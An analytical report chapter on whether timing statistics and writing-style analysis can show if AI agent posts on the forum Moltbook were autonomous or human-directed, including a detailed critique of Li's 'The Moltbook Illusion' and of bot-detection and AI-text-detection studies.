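Posts can also be spread too evenly. A program that posts every 65 minutes moves forward by one five-minute slot of the hour each time, so after 120 posts each slot has exactly 10. The χ² is then 0, which is extremely unlikely by chance. The same test works on the seconds within a minute.

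Peaks of this kind can persist even when spammers imitate people's daily rhythm. Lantern, an online collection of research findings, summarises Verkamp and Gupta's 2013 study of Twitter spam that drowned out protesters. In both the Russian and Mexican campaigns, spam was heaviest at the same times of day as legitimate tweets, but it spiked at 5 minutes past the hour in Russia and 15 minutes past in Mexico, a sign of scheduled jobs.

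### Days and nights

Chu and colleagues plotted when their labelled accounts tweeted. Humans were most active in the daytime and from Monday to Friday. Bots were about equally active every day of the week, with only a small drop late at night. Some bot software already had a setting for tweeting only between chosen hours.

Other researchers separated personal accounts from "managed" ones, which staff ran for companies. Discover's *Statistics catch Twitter bots in the act* quotes their finding that personal accounts became busier through the day and peaked at 9 pm, while managed accounts were busiest from 9 am to 6 pm, with a dip around lunch. Automated accounts had peaks at various times. According to Imperial College London, the researchers explained that many automated accounts react to outside events and so have no daily routine.

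Automated activity can also be concentrated in a few hours of the day. Long and Huang (2026), in *Manufactured Authenticity*, studied 50,895 accounts that had each launched at least 15 cryptocurrency tokens on a site called Pump.fun. They calculated the entropy of the hours at which each account launched tokens. Activity spread evenly around the clock would score 4.58 bits. The fastest group, whose typical account launched a token about every five minutes while active, scored 1.97 bits, equivalent to activity spread evenly over about four hours, and had no weekend launches. The slowest group scored 2.98 bits, equivalent to about eight hours, and made 21 percent of its launches at weekends. So the group whose speed looked most automated was the furthest from round-the-clock activity. Long and Huang suggest that these accounts worked in compressed sessions, and describe such behavior as "automation-consistent"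 without inferring who or what was acting.

An agent may likewise seem to sleep because its operator shuts the laptop it runs on at night, or because the people and agents it replies to are quiet then. Continuous activity is stronger evidence than a nightly gap. A person with insomnia might post through one night, but *Autoreflection* notes that no human is likely to post on the exact hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. If the posts were less precisely timed, an analyst would also have to rule out several people sharing the account in shifts.

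### Accounts that move together

A bot whose own timing looks human may still be detectable because it acts in step with other accounts. *On-Demand Bot Detection and Archival System*, by Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen, describes DeBot, which looks for unusually high correlation between Twitter accounts. Between August 2015 and February 2017, it collected more than 710,000 accounts that it classed as bots. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) explains that this approach compares accounts' activity over time using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of one sequence to line it up with another. Two accounts can therefore match even if one lags behind. Accounts with closely matching sequences are then grouped into a cluster.

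Mazza, Cresci and colleagues (2019), in *RTbust*, developed a similar method for retweets. They collected all Italian retweets from two weeks in June 2018, nearly 10 million, and kept the 63,762 accounts that averaged between 2 and 50 a day. The method has three steps:

1. Record, second by second, whether an account retweeted something and when the original tweet had appeared, then shorten the long stretches of inactivity.
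2. Train a neural network to compress each record into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. Eight numbers were enough.
3. Look for dense clusters of accounts with similar numbers, and label every account in a cluster a bot and every other account human.

On about 1,000 accounts that the researchers had labelled by hand, 93 percent of the accounts the method flagged were bots, and it caught 81 percent of all the bots. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.87, compared with 0.43 for Botometer. Flagging the accounts that retweeted most scored 0.36, so retweet volume alone does not explain the result. The method also found two previously unknown botnets, one of 44 accounts that promoted cars and one of almost 300 that promoted the pop singer Valerio Scanu.

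Mazza and colleagues assume that bots under common control form dense clusters, while people behave too differently from one another to do so. Independent AI agents may also cluster, because thousands of OpenClaw agents with unrelated operators start with the same half-hour heartbeat, and one popular post can draw replies from many of them. A cluster may therefore mean only that the agents run the same software or read the same forum. Even if they share an operator, matching timing doesn't show whether that person ordered the posts.

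### What a heartbeat produces

An agent on a regular heartbeat may not post regularly, because the heartbeat determines when the agent wakes, and it may then find nothing worth posting. Some researchers nonetheless expect regular posting. Luo and colleagues, for instance, write that the gaps between OpenClaw agents' posts should cluster near 30 minutes.

Let an agent wake every T hours and post with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The chance that its next post comes at the kth waking is

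(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · p

because it must stay silent k − 1 times and then post. This is a geometric distribution, in which the number of wakings until the next post has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Multiplying both by T gives the gap in hours:

mean gap = T / p

standard deviation = T · √(1 − p) / p

CoV = √(1 − p)

The heartbeat interval T cancels out, so changing it from 30 minutes to four hours has no effect on the coefficient of variation (CoV). The CoV depends only on how often the agent chooses to post at each heartbeat.

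| Share of wakings with a post (p) | Mean gap with a 30-minute heartbeat | CoV | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 minutes | 0 | −1 |
| 90% | 33 minutes | 0.32 | −0.52 |
| 75% | 40 minutes | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 1 hour | 0.71 | −0.17 |
| 25% | 2 hours | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| 10% | 5 hours | 0.95 | −0.03 |

The CoV falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three quarters of its wakings, so looking for a low CoV misses agents that post selectively. An agent that posts at one waking in ten is almost indistinguishable from random by this measure, even with a perfectly regular timer and no human intervention.

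The timer would still show in the minutes of the hour at which the account posts. Every gap in the model is a whole multiple of 30 minutes, so all the posts fall at the same two points of the hour, and a chi-squared test would detect this pattern given enough posts. In practice the peaks will be blurred because a language model takes a varying amount of time to read and write, and restarting the software may shift the timer to a different minute. An analyst should still check the minutes before concluding from a high CoV that an account has no schedule.

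The model assumes that each decision to post is independent of the last. If an agent posts at every heartbeat while it is following a discussion and then posts nothing for a day, the CoV of its gaps will be higher than √(1 − p) and can exceed 1, as a person's can.

### Interruptions

A single failure can also make a regular agent look irregular. For example, an agent that posts every four hours except during one server outage has eighteen gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours.

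- Mean gap: (18 × 4 + 44) / 19 = 6.11 hours
- Mean squared gap: (18 × 16 + 44²) / 19 = 117.05
- Standard deviation: √(117.05 − 6.11²) = 8.93 hours
- CoV: 8.93 / 6.11 = 1.46

With the outage, B is about 0.19, which is burstier than random posting, though no person intervened in anything the agent posted. The CoV also falls in a range that *The Moltbook Illusion* considers inconsistent with a regular heartbeat. Checking the individual gaps would prevent the mistake of ruling out a regular heartbeat, because the median gap is still exactly 4 hours and the CoV drops to 0 when the longest gap is removed.

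Outages are only one cause of irregular timing in automated accounts. *Autoreflection* lists others: mentions that wake an agent between heartbeats, signals from other software, limits on how often a site accepts requests, automatic retries, and operators running out of credit for the model. The writer concludes that regular timing can establish that an account is automated, while irregular timing is only weak evidence of a person.

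People can also disturb an agent's timing without touching its content. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, the researchers scheduled their agents to wake every 20 minutes for a week. That would make 504 sessions each, but they obtained about 400. When a session ran into a server or site limit, they restarted it by hand, sometimes at a higher or lower frequency. A timing test might correctly detect human intervention in those records, but the intervention was a restart, not an instruction about what to post.

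### Who chose the content

Timing can show that an account keeps a schedule, acts faster than anyone can type, or stays active for days without a gap for sleep. None of these patterns shows who chose the content, since a person's instructions and an agent's own decisions can go through the same software.

A person who schedules a month of prewritten posts for nine each morning will leave the same timestamps as an agent that runs at nine each morning and posts on a subject it chooses. In both cases, the CoV will be close to 0.

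Speed has the same limitation. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where agents can offer people paid tasks. The median gap between tasks was 240 seconds for those posted through the programming interface, compared with 2,021 seconds for those posted through the website. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. The researchers treat these bursts as a sign of automation but caution that people can use the interface directly. For example, someone could write twenty tasks in a spreadsheet over a week and have a script upload them in ten minutes. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports a median gap of 0.012 seconds for one very active Moltbook agent, which is too short for a person typing but could still come from a script posting what a person wrote.

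An agent can be active around the clock because of a single human instruction. If an operator tells an agent on Monday to reply to every post that mentions a product, the agent may still be replying at four in the morning on Thursday. Those replies are human-directed, but their timing does not distinguish them from replies the agent decided on its own to write.

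## Timing evidence on Moltbook

Most Moltbook agents ran on similar software with a similar timer, so the forum looked like a good place to try timing tests. The most ambitious attempt is *The Moltbook Illusion* by Ning Li of Tsinghua University. Li released it on 7 February 2026, ten days after the forum opened, and extended it five days later. The Network Contagion Research Institute, a group that tracks online influence, had already examined about 47,000 early posts and called their attribution to humans or AI "fundamentally ambiguous". Li replied that the right signals could solve the problem, and concluded that the viral stories about conscious, religious and hostile agents were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

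Li reasoned that an agent left alone wakes on its heartbeat and posts at fairly even intervals, but a person who tells it to post immediately makes the intervals uneven. A low coefficient of variation (CoV) in the gaps between posts should therefore indicate autonomy, and a high CoV should indicate human influence.

### Sorting authors by their gaps

The extended version of Li's paper covers fourteen days, with 226,938 posts from 55,932 agents. Li measured the gaps between posts and ignored comments, because a mention can prompt an agent to reply at any time. Only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts could be classified, which left out the other 82 percent. The original version covered ten days and 22,020 agents, and required only three posts.

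| CoV | Li's reading | Original version (7,807 authors) | Extended version (9,838 authors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous | 16.2% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced | 27.0% | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced | 9.8% | 16.9% |

A few more days of data and a stricter minimum reduced the "autonomous" share from 26.5 to 15.3 percent and raised the "human-influenced" share from 36.8 to 54.8 percent. This is probably partly due to arithmetic, because an author with three posts has only two gaps, a and b, and a CoV of |a − b| / (a + b). If the author posts at random, the middle post is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so the CoV is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Half of such authors would count as autonomous and none as human-influenced.

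With five posts, an account that posts at random times still has about a 20 percent chance of scoring below 0.5, so some of the 15.3 percent may have no schedule. If Li's code used the other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of gaps, the chances are about 35 percent with three posts and 13 percent with five.

The labels also depend on the period studied. When Li repeated the classification over different stretches of the two weeks, the autonomous share ranged from 9.2 percent before the site's shutdown to 47.9 percent after it reopened. Li attributes this to longer records showing more irregularity and newly registered agents adding regular heartbeats. But new agents also have short records, which tend to score low whoever is posting.

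Li took the original distribution as a sign of two populations because it seemed to have clusters at both ends. The shares in the table do not show these clusters. Authors were most concentrated between 0.5 and 1.0 in both versions, after allowing for the categories' different widths. The overall distribution has a single peak, though there may be smaller peaks within the categories.

Under the simple model in the previous section, an unattended agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its checks, which is more than four posts a day on a four-hour schedule. Li's agents averaged about four posts each over the whole period, though many joined late. Such selective posting is consistent with Li's description of the heartbeat, in which an agent decides at each check whether to post.

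The study's most serious limitation, which Li acknowledges, is that it includes no posts known to be autonomous or human-prompted, so it cannot give an error rate for the labels. Li recommends controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. Li also notes that an operator could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts at regular intervals. Moving the thresholds up or down by 0.1 did not change the main patterns, but this tests only whether the exact cut-offs matter.

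### Thirty minutes or four hours?

Li expected agents to check Moltbook every four hours or more, while Luo and colleagues expected gaps near 30 minutes. The four-hour figure comes from Moltbook's instructions to agents on how often to visit the site. The 30-minute figure is the default heartbeat in OpenClaw's documentation, which also lists a one-hour default for operators who connect to Anthropic's models with certain kinds of login.

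Moltbook then changed the four hours in its instructions to 30 minutes. *Form Without Function*, a University of Passau study that compared 41 archived copies of the instruction files, dates the change to 5 February.

The change falls inside Li's fourteen days. Suppose an agent obeyed the instructions perfectly, posted at every check, and spent equal time under the old and new schedules. It would have eight half-hour gaps for every four-hour gap:

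- Mean gap: (4 + 8 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.89 hours
- Mean squared gap: (16 + 8 × 0.25) / 9 = 2.00
- Standard deviation: √(2.00 − 0.89²) = 1.10 hours
- CoV: 1.10 / 0.89 = 1.24

Li's method would label this agent human-influenced because it followed the new instructions.

OpenClaw's settings can also produce irregular posting. Its documentation shows operators how to restrict heartbeats to active hours, for example from 9:00 to 22:00. An agent that posted every half-hour in that window would have 25 half-hour gaps a day and one of 11.5 hours. Its CoV would be 2.29, in Li's most irregular category. The software also skips a heartbeat if the agent is busy or has no task due, and a finished background job can wake the agent early. These features are in the April 2026 documentation, so some may have been added after Li collected the data.

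An operator can also trigger a heartbeat immediately with a single command. The operator then chooses the timing, but if the command is only an instruction to look for anything urgent, the agent still decides what to post.

### Content and ownership

Li recognised that unreliable hosting or differences between agents' personalities might also make posting irregular, so he looked for other evidence of human influence. He checked whether the owners' Twitter accounts had no followers, since such accounts might be disposable. In the original version, 18.3 percent of the most regular agents had owners with no followers, compared with 28.5 percent of the most irregular.

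Li also had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, rate every post for signs of human influence. Strong signs of a completed task added 0.30 to the score, marketing added up to 0.25, and a forced or theatrical AI identity added up to 0.20. Generic or unnatural wording added smaller amounts. The average score rose from 0.057 among authors who posted most regularly to 0.118 among those who posted most irregularly, and Li wrote that the independent signals converged.

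In the extended version, the timing signal no longer agreed with the content and ownership signals. Cramér's V, which measures association between categories from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match), was 0.04 for timing and content and the same for timing and ownership, so there was practically no association. Li's revised explanation is that the signals capture separate aspects of an agent's behavior. That may be true, but then content and ownership cannot confirm that the timing labels are right.

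Even a strong association would have been hard to interpret, because an agent may promote a cryptocurrency without being asked, and language models readily produce theatrical talk about being an AI. Li also did not check Grok's ratings against those of human raters.

The timing labels can mislead, because irregular posting does not show that a person intervened each time. Li found 118 posts with the same "Karma for Karma" message, all from authors in the most irregular category, and described them as classic spam. A person may well have written the message, but a script could easily post 118 copies of it in uneven bursts.

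Li also used the labels to estimate how quickly human influence fades in a discussion, and found a half-life of 0.65 reply levels. Posts by human-influenced authors averaged 108 words, and replies two levels down averaged 19. But the averages were almost the same when autonomous authors started the discussion, at 113 and 22 words. The half-life therefore seems to measure how much shorter replies are than posts, whoever started the discussion.

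### The shutdown

Without support from content or ownership, the extended version relies mainly on a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some subjects differently from others. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li. When it reopened on 3 February, every agent's login token had been cancelled, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li argued that people who were actively prompting their agents would notice and reconnect first, while agents running unattended would stay offline until their owners found out.

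The results seemed to fit. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent of all authors. A difference that large is extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the shutdown itself may have created the irregular timing. Li's Methods describe removing gaps shorter than one second, to exclude duplicate submissions, and mention no removal of the shutdown gap. If it stayed in, every agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has one gap of at least 44 hours in its record. The outage example in the previous section had 18 four-hour gaps and one of 44 hours. With m four-hour gaps instead of 18, the formula reduces to

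CoV = 10√m / (m + 11)

| Four-hour gaps (m) | CoV with the shutdown gap |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.24 |
| 11 | 1.51 |
| 40 | 1.24 |
| 73 | 1.02 |

Apart from the shutdown, fourteen days can contain at most 73 four-hour gaps between posts. Any account that posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown, and had enough posts to classify, would therefore score above 1.0 and count as human-influenced.

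This could explain most or all of the experiment's result. Many of the agents that posted within six hours of the restart had probably been active before the shutdown, and those agents have the long gap. The full population also includes agents that left before the shutdown or joined well after it, which don't have the gap. Early returners would therefore look more irregular even if people prompted them no more than other agents. To test Li's idea, an analyst could classify agents using only their posts from before the shutdown and then see which returned first.

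Return times would be ambiguous evidence even if they showed a clear pattern, because a person had to reconnect every agent. An early return shows that the owner was paying attention, but that owner may still let the agent choose its own posts.

Li's account of the experiment is also inconsistent about which agents the token reset held back. Li writes in one passage that the reset held back regular agents because their owners had to notice the outage, and in another that it interrupted human prompting, so any content that persisted must have come from autonomous interaction. The paper also gives two figures for the overall share of irregular authors, 36.9 percent beside the early-return result and 54.8 percent in the extended classification. The contrast with 87.7 percent is much smaller if the higher figure is used.

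The dates are also inconsistent. According to the Methods, the shutdown lasted from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours. Starting a day later would give just under 44 hours, and the introduction mentions 1 February in one place.

The extent of the outage is also unclear. Li's own data include comments dated 2 February, which falls inside the shutdown on either set of dates. Luo and colleagues collected their Moltbook data through the site's public interface that day, and *Form Without Function* shows a spike in active agents. Perhaps the outage was partial, or some timestamps are wrong.

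Li says in an author's note that the study was done under extreme time pressure with extensive help from AI tools and may contain errors. Li also points readers to the published code and data, which should allow other researchers to recalculate the CoV without the shutdown gap.

### Six themes and their first authors

Li's best-known finding concerns six themes that had made news: consciousness, the lobster religion Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency, secret languages, and agents' talk of "my human". For each theme, Li used a keyword search to find the earliest matching post or comment, then looked up how regularly its author posted.

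In the original version, the first agents to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all had a CoV above 1.0. The first agent to write an anti-human post had a CoV of 0.88, which Li calls mixed. The first to mention "my human" and secret languages had posted too little to classify. Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, and concludes that a person prompted the first post about consciousness.

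This result is not surprising with only four classifiable authors. Four authors drawn at random from the original dataset, where 26.5 percent counted as autonomous, would include no autonomous author 29 percent of the time (0.735⁴). With the extended version's share of 15.3 percent, the figure would be 51 percent. These four also posted before the shutdown, so the records of any who continued afterwards may include the long gap.

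The keyword search may not have found where the themes began. It counted any post with the word "existence" as being about consciousness, and any post with the phrase "humans are" as anti-human, which would include "humans are kind". The earliest consciousness post, from 28 January, was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Nothing shows that later posts on the subject copied it or that it was the one that went viral.

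An author's overall timing also doesn't show who wrote a particular post. The founding announcement of Crustafarianism on 29 January declared that "63 Prophet seats remain". Li regarded the absurd humour and exact number as marks of human writing, but language models also write jokes with exact numbers. The operator's claim that the agent founded the religion overnight may be false, but the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the agent's whole posting record cannot show whether it is.

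Li also compared how common certain themes were before and after the shutdown. Anti-human content fell from 0.43 to 0.14 percent of posts, which Li took as a sign that it had depended on people who were slow to reconnect. But "my human" also fell, from 17.2 to 7.0 percent, and Li attributed that theme to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. So a theme can decline sharply even if people weren't behind it. The mix of posts also changed, with marketing rising from 20.1 to 28.0 percent.

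The extended version classifies a theme as probably human-seeded if its share fell by more than half, even when its first author's timing is unclear. Under that rule, the anti-human posts count as probably human-seeded, based on the original figures.

None of the six themes had a first author who was known to post on a regular schedule, so the timing is not evidence that the themes were spontaneous, as headlines presented them. Harlan Stewart traced viral screenshots to people who were marketing apps, which is better evidence of human involvement because it identifies who stood to gain.

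### Irregular timing as a sign of automation

*Form Without Function* interprets the same statistic in nearly the opposite way. The researchers collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, and examined the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end. They counted posts and comments together and called an agent irregular if its CoV was 0.7 or higher. By that threshold, 99 of the 100 agents were irregular.

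Under Li's reading, irregularity this large would suggest that people were constantly intervening. The Passau researchers concluded that the agents were automated, because the median gaps were all below four minutes, and many were below one. Of the 545,833 gaps they analysed, 26 percent were shorter than one second. The agents acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, much as a program does when it runs a batch of tasks and then stops.

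The two studies measured different things. Li excluded comments, which increase the number of very short gaps. Li also removed gaps of less than a second as duplicates, although the Passau researchers treated such gaps as some of the clearest signs of software. The 100 busiest agents are also not typical of the forum. Still, the comparison shows that a high CoV can come from a script running at full speed as well as from a person interrupting a schedule.

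The researchers also compared the distribution of the pooled gaps with the one that random timing (a Poisson process) would produce. The maximum difference was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out a match. But pooling contributes to the mismatch. If 100 agents each posted at random but at different average rates, their pooled gaps would not fit a single Poisson process. The sub-second gaps are more informative, since nobody can read a post and type a reply that fast.

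In the wider record, posts that received any comments got the first after a median of 55 seconds, and a tenth of them got one within 6 seconds. This is strong evidence that software was monitoring the feed, but not that the software was acting autonomously.

### Two timing checks on one sample

Luo and colleagues used two methods to flag agents that people might be controlling. To test whether these accounts explained the resemblance they had found between agents and their owners, they removed the flagged agents and repeated the analysis. Most of the resemblance remained. The two methods treated the same 10,659 agents differently, which is more useful for telling autonomous agents apart from human-directed ones.

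The first method used four warning signs and flagged any agent that met at least three:

- less than 10 percent of its posts appeared between midnight and 8:00 in US Eastern Time;
- it was inactive for more than 12 hours in a row;
- its activity was unusually uneven across the hours of the day;
- more than 90 percent of its posts appeared at the weekend.

This method flagged 942 agents, or 8.8 percent of the sample. The second method, Li's threshold of a CoV above 1.0, flagged 2,142 agents, or 20.1 percent.

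Both percentages understate the share of testable agents that each method flagged. Only 4,197 of the agents had the three posts that both methods required. Of those, the first method flagged 22 percent and the second 51 percent. The remaining 6,462 agents had posted too little for either test, so neither method could rule out human control.

Ordinary agents with short records can also show several of the warning signs. If an agent posts three times at random hours, the chance that none of its posts falls in the eight-hour night window is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. Gaps of more than 12 hours are common for any agent that posts rarely. The data covered only 27 January to 2 February, and the forum grew explosively over the weekend between those dates, so many agents that joined then would have posted mostly at the weekend. The fixed time zone can also make human posting look autonomous. Midnight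 in New York is early afternoon in Beijing, so a person there could post by hand all afternoon and appear to be active through the night.

Luo and colleagues' 51 percent is evidence that the shutdown does not explain all of Li's irregular authors. Luo's data end before the site reopened, so the figure cannot be due to long gaps across the restart. Many agents posted unevenly from the start, whether because people prompted them, they posted selectively, or their hosting failed.

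Luo and colleagues cite activity around the clock as evidence that most posting was automated. They measured how evenly all the posts were spread over the day, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even, and got 0.984. But this figure pools thousands of accounts, and people in America, Europe and Asia who all sleep at night can together produce a nearly even spread. The statistic would be stronger evidence if it were calculated for individual accounts with many posts.

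Without ground truth about which agents are autonomous, researchers cannot calculate a likelihood ratio for any of these flags. The Moltbook data give only the combined rate at which autonomous and human-directed agents exceed a CoV of 1.0. That rate is compatible with the flag being strong evidence, no evidence, or evidence for the opposite conclusion.

### When the instructions changed

Agents that check Moltbook unattended fetch instruction files from its server and follow them, while people who dictate posts need not read these files. If activity changes soon after a file's wording changes, that suggests agents are following the instructions without a person prompting each step.

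*Form Without Function* identified six such changes. The most relevant came around 1 March, when Moltbook redesigned its checklist and added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Daily posts fell 48 percent, from 33,868 to 17,616. Because the new line was advice and did not block anyone from posting, the drop suggests that many of the earlier posts had come from agents carrying out the checklist.

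The comparison is rough. The researchers had only four days of data after the redesign, which changed several instructions at once. Another revision on 25 February had also coincided with a jump from about 12,000 to 32,000 posts a day, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Hard limits are less useful for telling agents from people, because they constrain people posting through an agent's account as much as the agent itself. On 8 February, for example, Moltbook capped how much new agents could do on their first day, and their average number of actions fell by 88 percent.

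The switch from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February could support a similar test of individual accounts. An account that had been posting every four hours and began posting every half hour soon after the file changed was very probably fetching and following Moltbook's instructions, since a person posting by hand would have little reason to change rhythm that day. Posts that fit the schedule before and after the change would be good candidates for autonomous actions, although an operator could still have told the agent what to write at its next check.

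## Writing style

Outsiders can see the text of every public post as well as its timestamp. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can help answer three questions about that text: whether a machine wrote it, which model wrote it, and which person's writing it resembles. Researchers have become much better at answering all three since 2025. But the answers don't directly show who decided to make the post, because a person can order a post and leave the wording to a model, and an agent can sound like its owner when nobody has told it what to write.

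### Did a machine write it?

Many detectors use word probabilities. A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and usually picking one of the likelier ones. People more often choose words that a model would not expect. The detector runs a text through a language model, records the probability p that the model gives to each word that actually comes next, and averages the logarithms over all n words:

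score = (1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Predictable text scores close to 0, and the detector flags anything above a chosen threshold.

Short posts are hard to judge because one unusual word can change the result. Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 score −0.83. Replacing the last word with slang that has a probability of 0.01 lowers the score to −1.68. In a 400-word essay, the same substitution would lower the score by less than 0.01.

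*When Detection Fails* (2025) tested detectors on tweets. When a small Llama model wrote the tweets, seven methods based on word probabilities scored at most 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on labelled tweets scored between 0.69 and 0.99, but even it had difficulty with a version of GPT-4o further trained for this kind of writing.

Large general-purpose models can now do the same job without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and a simple prompt, with no web access or writing samples. Across more than 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, did equally well. However, the documents averaged 751 words, much longer than the posts of about 470 characters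 that the typical Moltbook agent wrote in Luo and colleagues' sample.

Measuring a detector's accuracy on Moltbook requires knowing which posts people typed. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that told Moltbook texts from Reddit texts on the same five topics with 95.2 percent accuracy. They caution that it distinguishes two sites, and any posts that people typed on Moltbook count as Moltbook texts. The classifier's clues also depend on which texts are compared. Moltbook posts used "I" 72 percent less often than the Reddit posts, but in Luo and colleagues' data, agents used it more often than their owners did on Twitter.

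Human prose on an agent's account is stronger evidence about who directed a post than machine prose is. A post that a person typed is human-directed by definition. Human prose can mislead mainly when an agent has copied someone else's words. This is a real possibility, since *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that agents often repeat templates word for word. Machine prose doesn't show that an agent acted alone, because a person may have ordered, outlined or approved the post.

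### Whose ideas are they?

Some newer detectors try to separate how a text is written from what its author decided to say. Desai and colleagues tested this on 860 documents. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model they tried.

| Who had the ideas | Who wrote the prose | Prose judged correctly | Ideas judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100% | 100% |
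| AI | Human | 100% | 98% |
| AI | AI | 97% | 89% |
| Human | AI | 81% | 99% |

The lowest figure, 81 percent, is partly due to how the benchmarks define AI prose, which includes any human text that has passed through a model. In one of them, the lightest edits changed a median of only 2 percent of the words.

Distinguishing the source of a text's ideas from the source of its wording can greatly change a detector's results. *IdeaLens* (2026) tested a specialised detector of the same name on human texts that AI had only polished or paraphrased. The detector labelled 95 percent of them human, compared with 44 percent for Pangram 4. It also flagged 68 percent of a set of stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, compared with 8 percent for Pangram 4.

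Of the tasks in stylometry, judging who had the ideas is the closest to judging who decided on a post. In the table, Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a human in 99 percent of AI-written texts with human ideas and in about 11 percent of those with AI ideas, a likelihood ratio of about 9. If that ratio held for agents, such an attribution would be useful evidence that someone had dictated a post.

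Detecting whether a post's ideas came from a human or an AI probably doesn't show whether a human directed the agent that wrote it. Many of the test documents with human ideas and AI prose began as complete human texts, so a person had supplied every claim and example. An operator who types "write something angry about humans" supplies almost nothing, and a detector could correctly attribute the ideas to AI even though the post is human-directed. Conversely, an agent that decides unprompted to summarise its owner's notes will publish human ideas.

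### Which model wrote it?

A simple classifier of model families works in three steps:

1. Collect texts from each family, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.
2. Count the words and pairs of words in each text, giving less weight to those that appear in nearly every text.
3. Learn how strongly each count points to each family. For a new text, add up the weighted counts and convert the totals into probabilities.

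*System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which a classifier of this kind told five chat systems apart 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. A neural network reached 97.1 percent, and 88.9 percent after the researchers shuffled the words. Formatting alone, such as headings and bullet points, gave 73.1 percent accuracy. Much of a model's signature is therefore in its vocabulary and layout, which a persona file can change with a line such as "write in lower case and never use lists".

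Accuracy falls when a classifier has less information about the text or the candidates are closely related. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a classifier choosing among eight families was right between 57 and 82 percent of the time, depending on which view of the text it received. Accuracy was 56 to 62 percent for telling one Llama model from a close relative. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) used word probabilities to test whether a particular model had written a 300-token passage (a token is a word or part of one), and most of its errors also came from models in the same family. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) treats the prompt and available context as a separate influence on the text, and tries to identify families under prompts not in the training data. Classifiers meant for agents need this kind of test because each agent has its own persona file and memory.

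Large models are very good at recognising text written by the biggest laboratories' models. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models. Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 99.8 percent of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35 percent of those from eight other laboratories. It attributed nearly all texts from the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, perhaps because their developers had trained them on Claude's output. It named the exact model for only one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

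Model identification mainly helps investigators find mismatches. If an agent normally writes like Claude and one post reads like GPT, a person may have drafted that post in ChatGPT and pasted it in. But the operator may instead have switched the agent to a different model and let it keep deciding what to post.

### Which person does it resemble?

The classic method compares function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which writers use without much thought on any topic. An analyst calculates how often each word appears in a disputed text and in each candidate's known writing. Each rate is then converted to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the average. A common measure of the distance between texts A and B, Burrows's Delta, is the average difference over n words:

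Δ = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Suppose the disputed text's z-score for "but" is 1.2, and two candidates score 1.0 and −0.5. The differences are 0.2 and 1.7, so the first candidate is closer on this word. The analyst repeats the comparison for perhaps a hundred words and picks the candidate with the smallest average difference.

An 80-word post may contain "but" once or not at all, so word frequencies measured from it are mostly noise. Analysts can pool many posts, but they must then assume that the same person wrote them all. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) extended classical methods to speeches and short social media posts, and found them useful even on this messy material.

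Large models can sometimes name an author from a single text, with no list of candidates. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 recent Reddit comments, and it named the right username for 31 percent of them. Its accuracy was 69 percent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year and 2 percent for those who had not posted there. It also did better on longer stories, identifying the writer of 14 percent of those under 500 words and 43 percent of those over 4,000.

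These methods work much less well when a model has written the prose. Pangram labelled about half of the 1,559 public peer reviews in the study as AI-generated, and the models identified the reviewer for only 1 to 4 percent of those. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer for 28 percent of the rest. Even rewording by another model reduced Opus 5.5's accuracy on the Reddit comments from 16.8 to 10.4 percent. An operator who tells an agent what to post but lets it do the writing will therefore usually leave little of their own style in the text.

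Text that resembles a person's writing may also be an AI's imitation. The researchers asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, giving it only their usernames and the community. It attributed at least one of its own imitations to the intended person for 45 percent of the 166 users whom it knew well and had identified from real comments.

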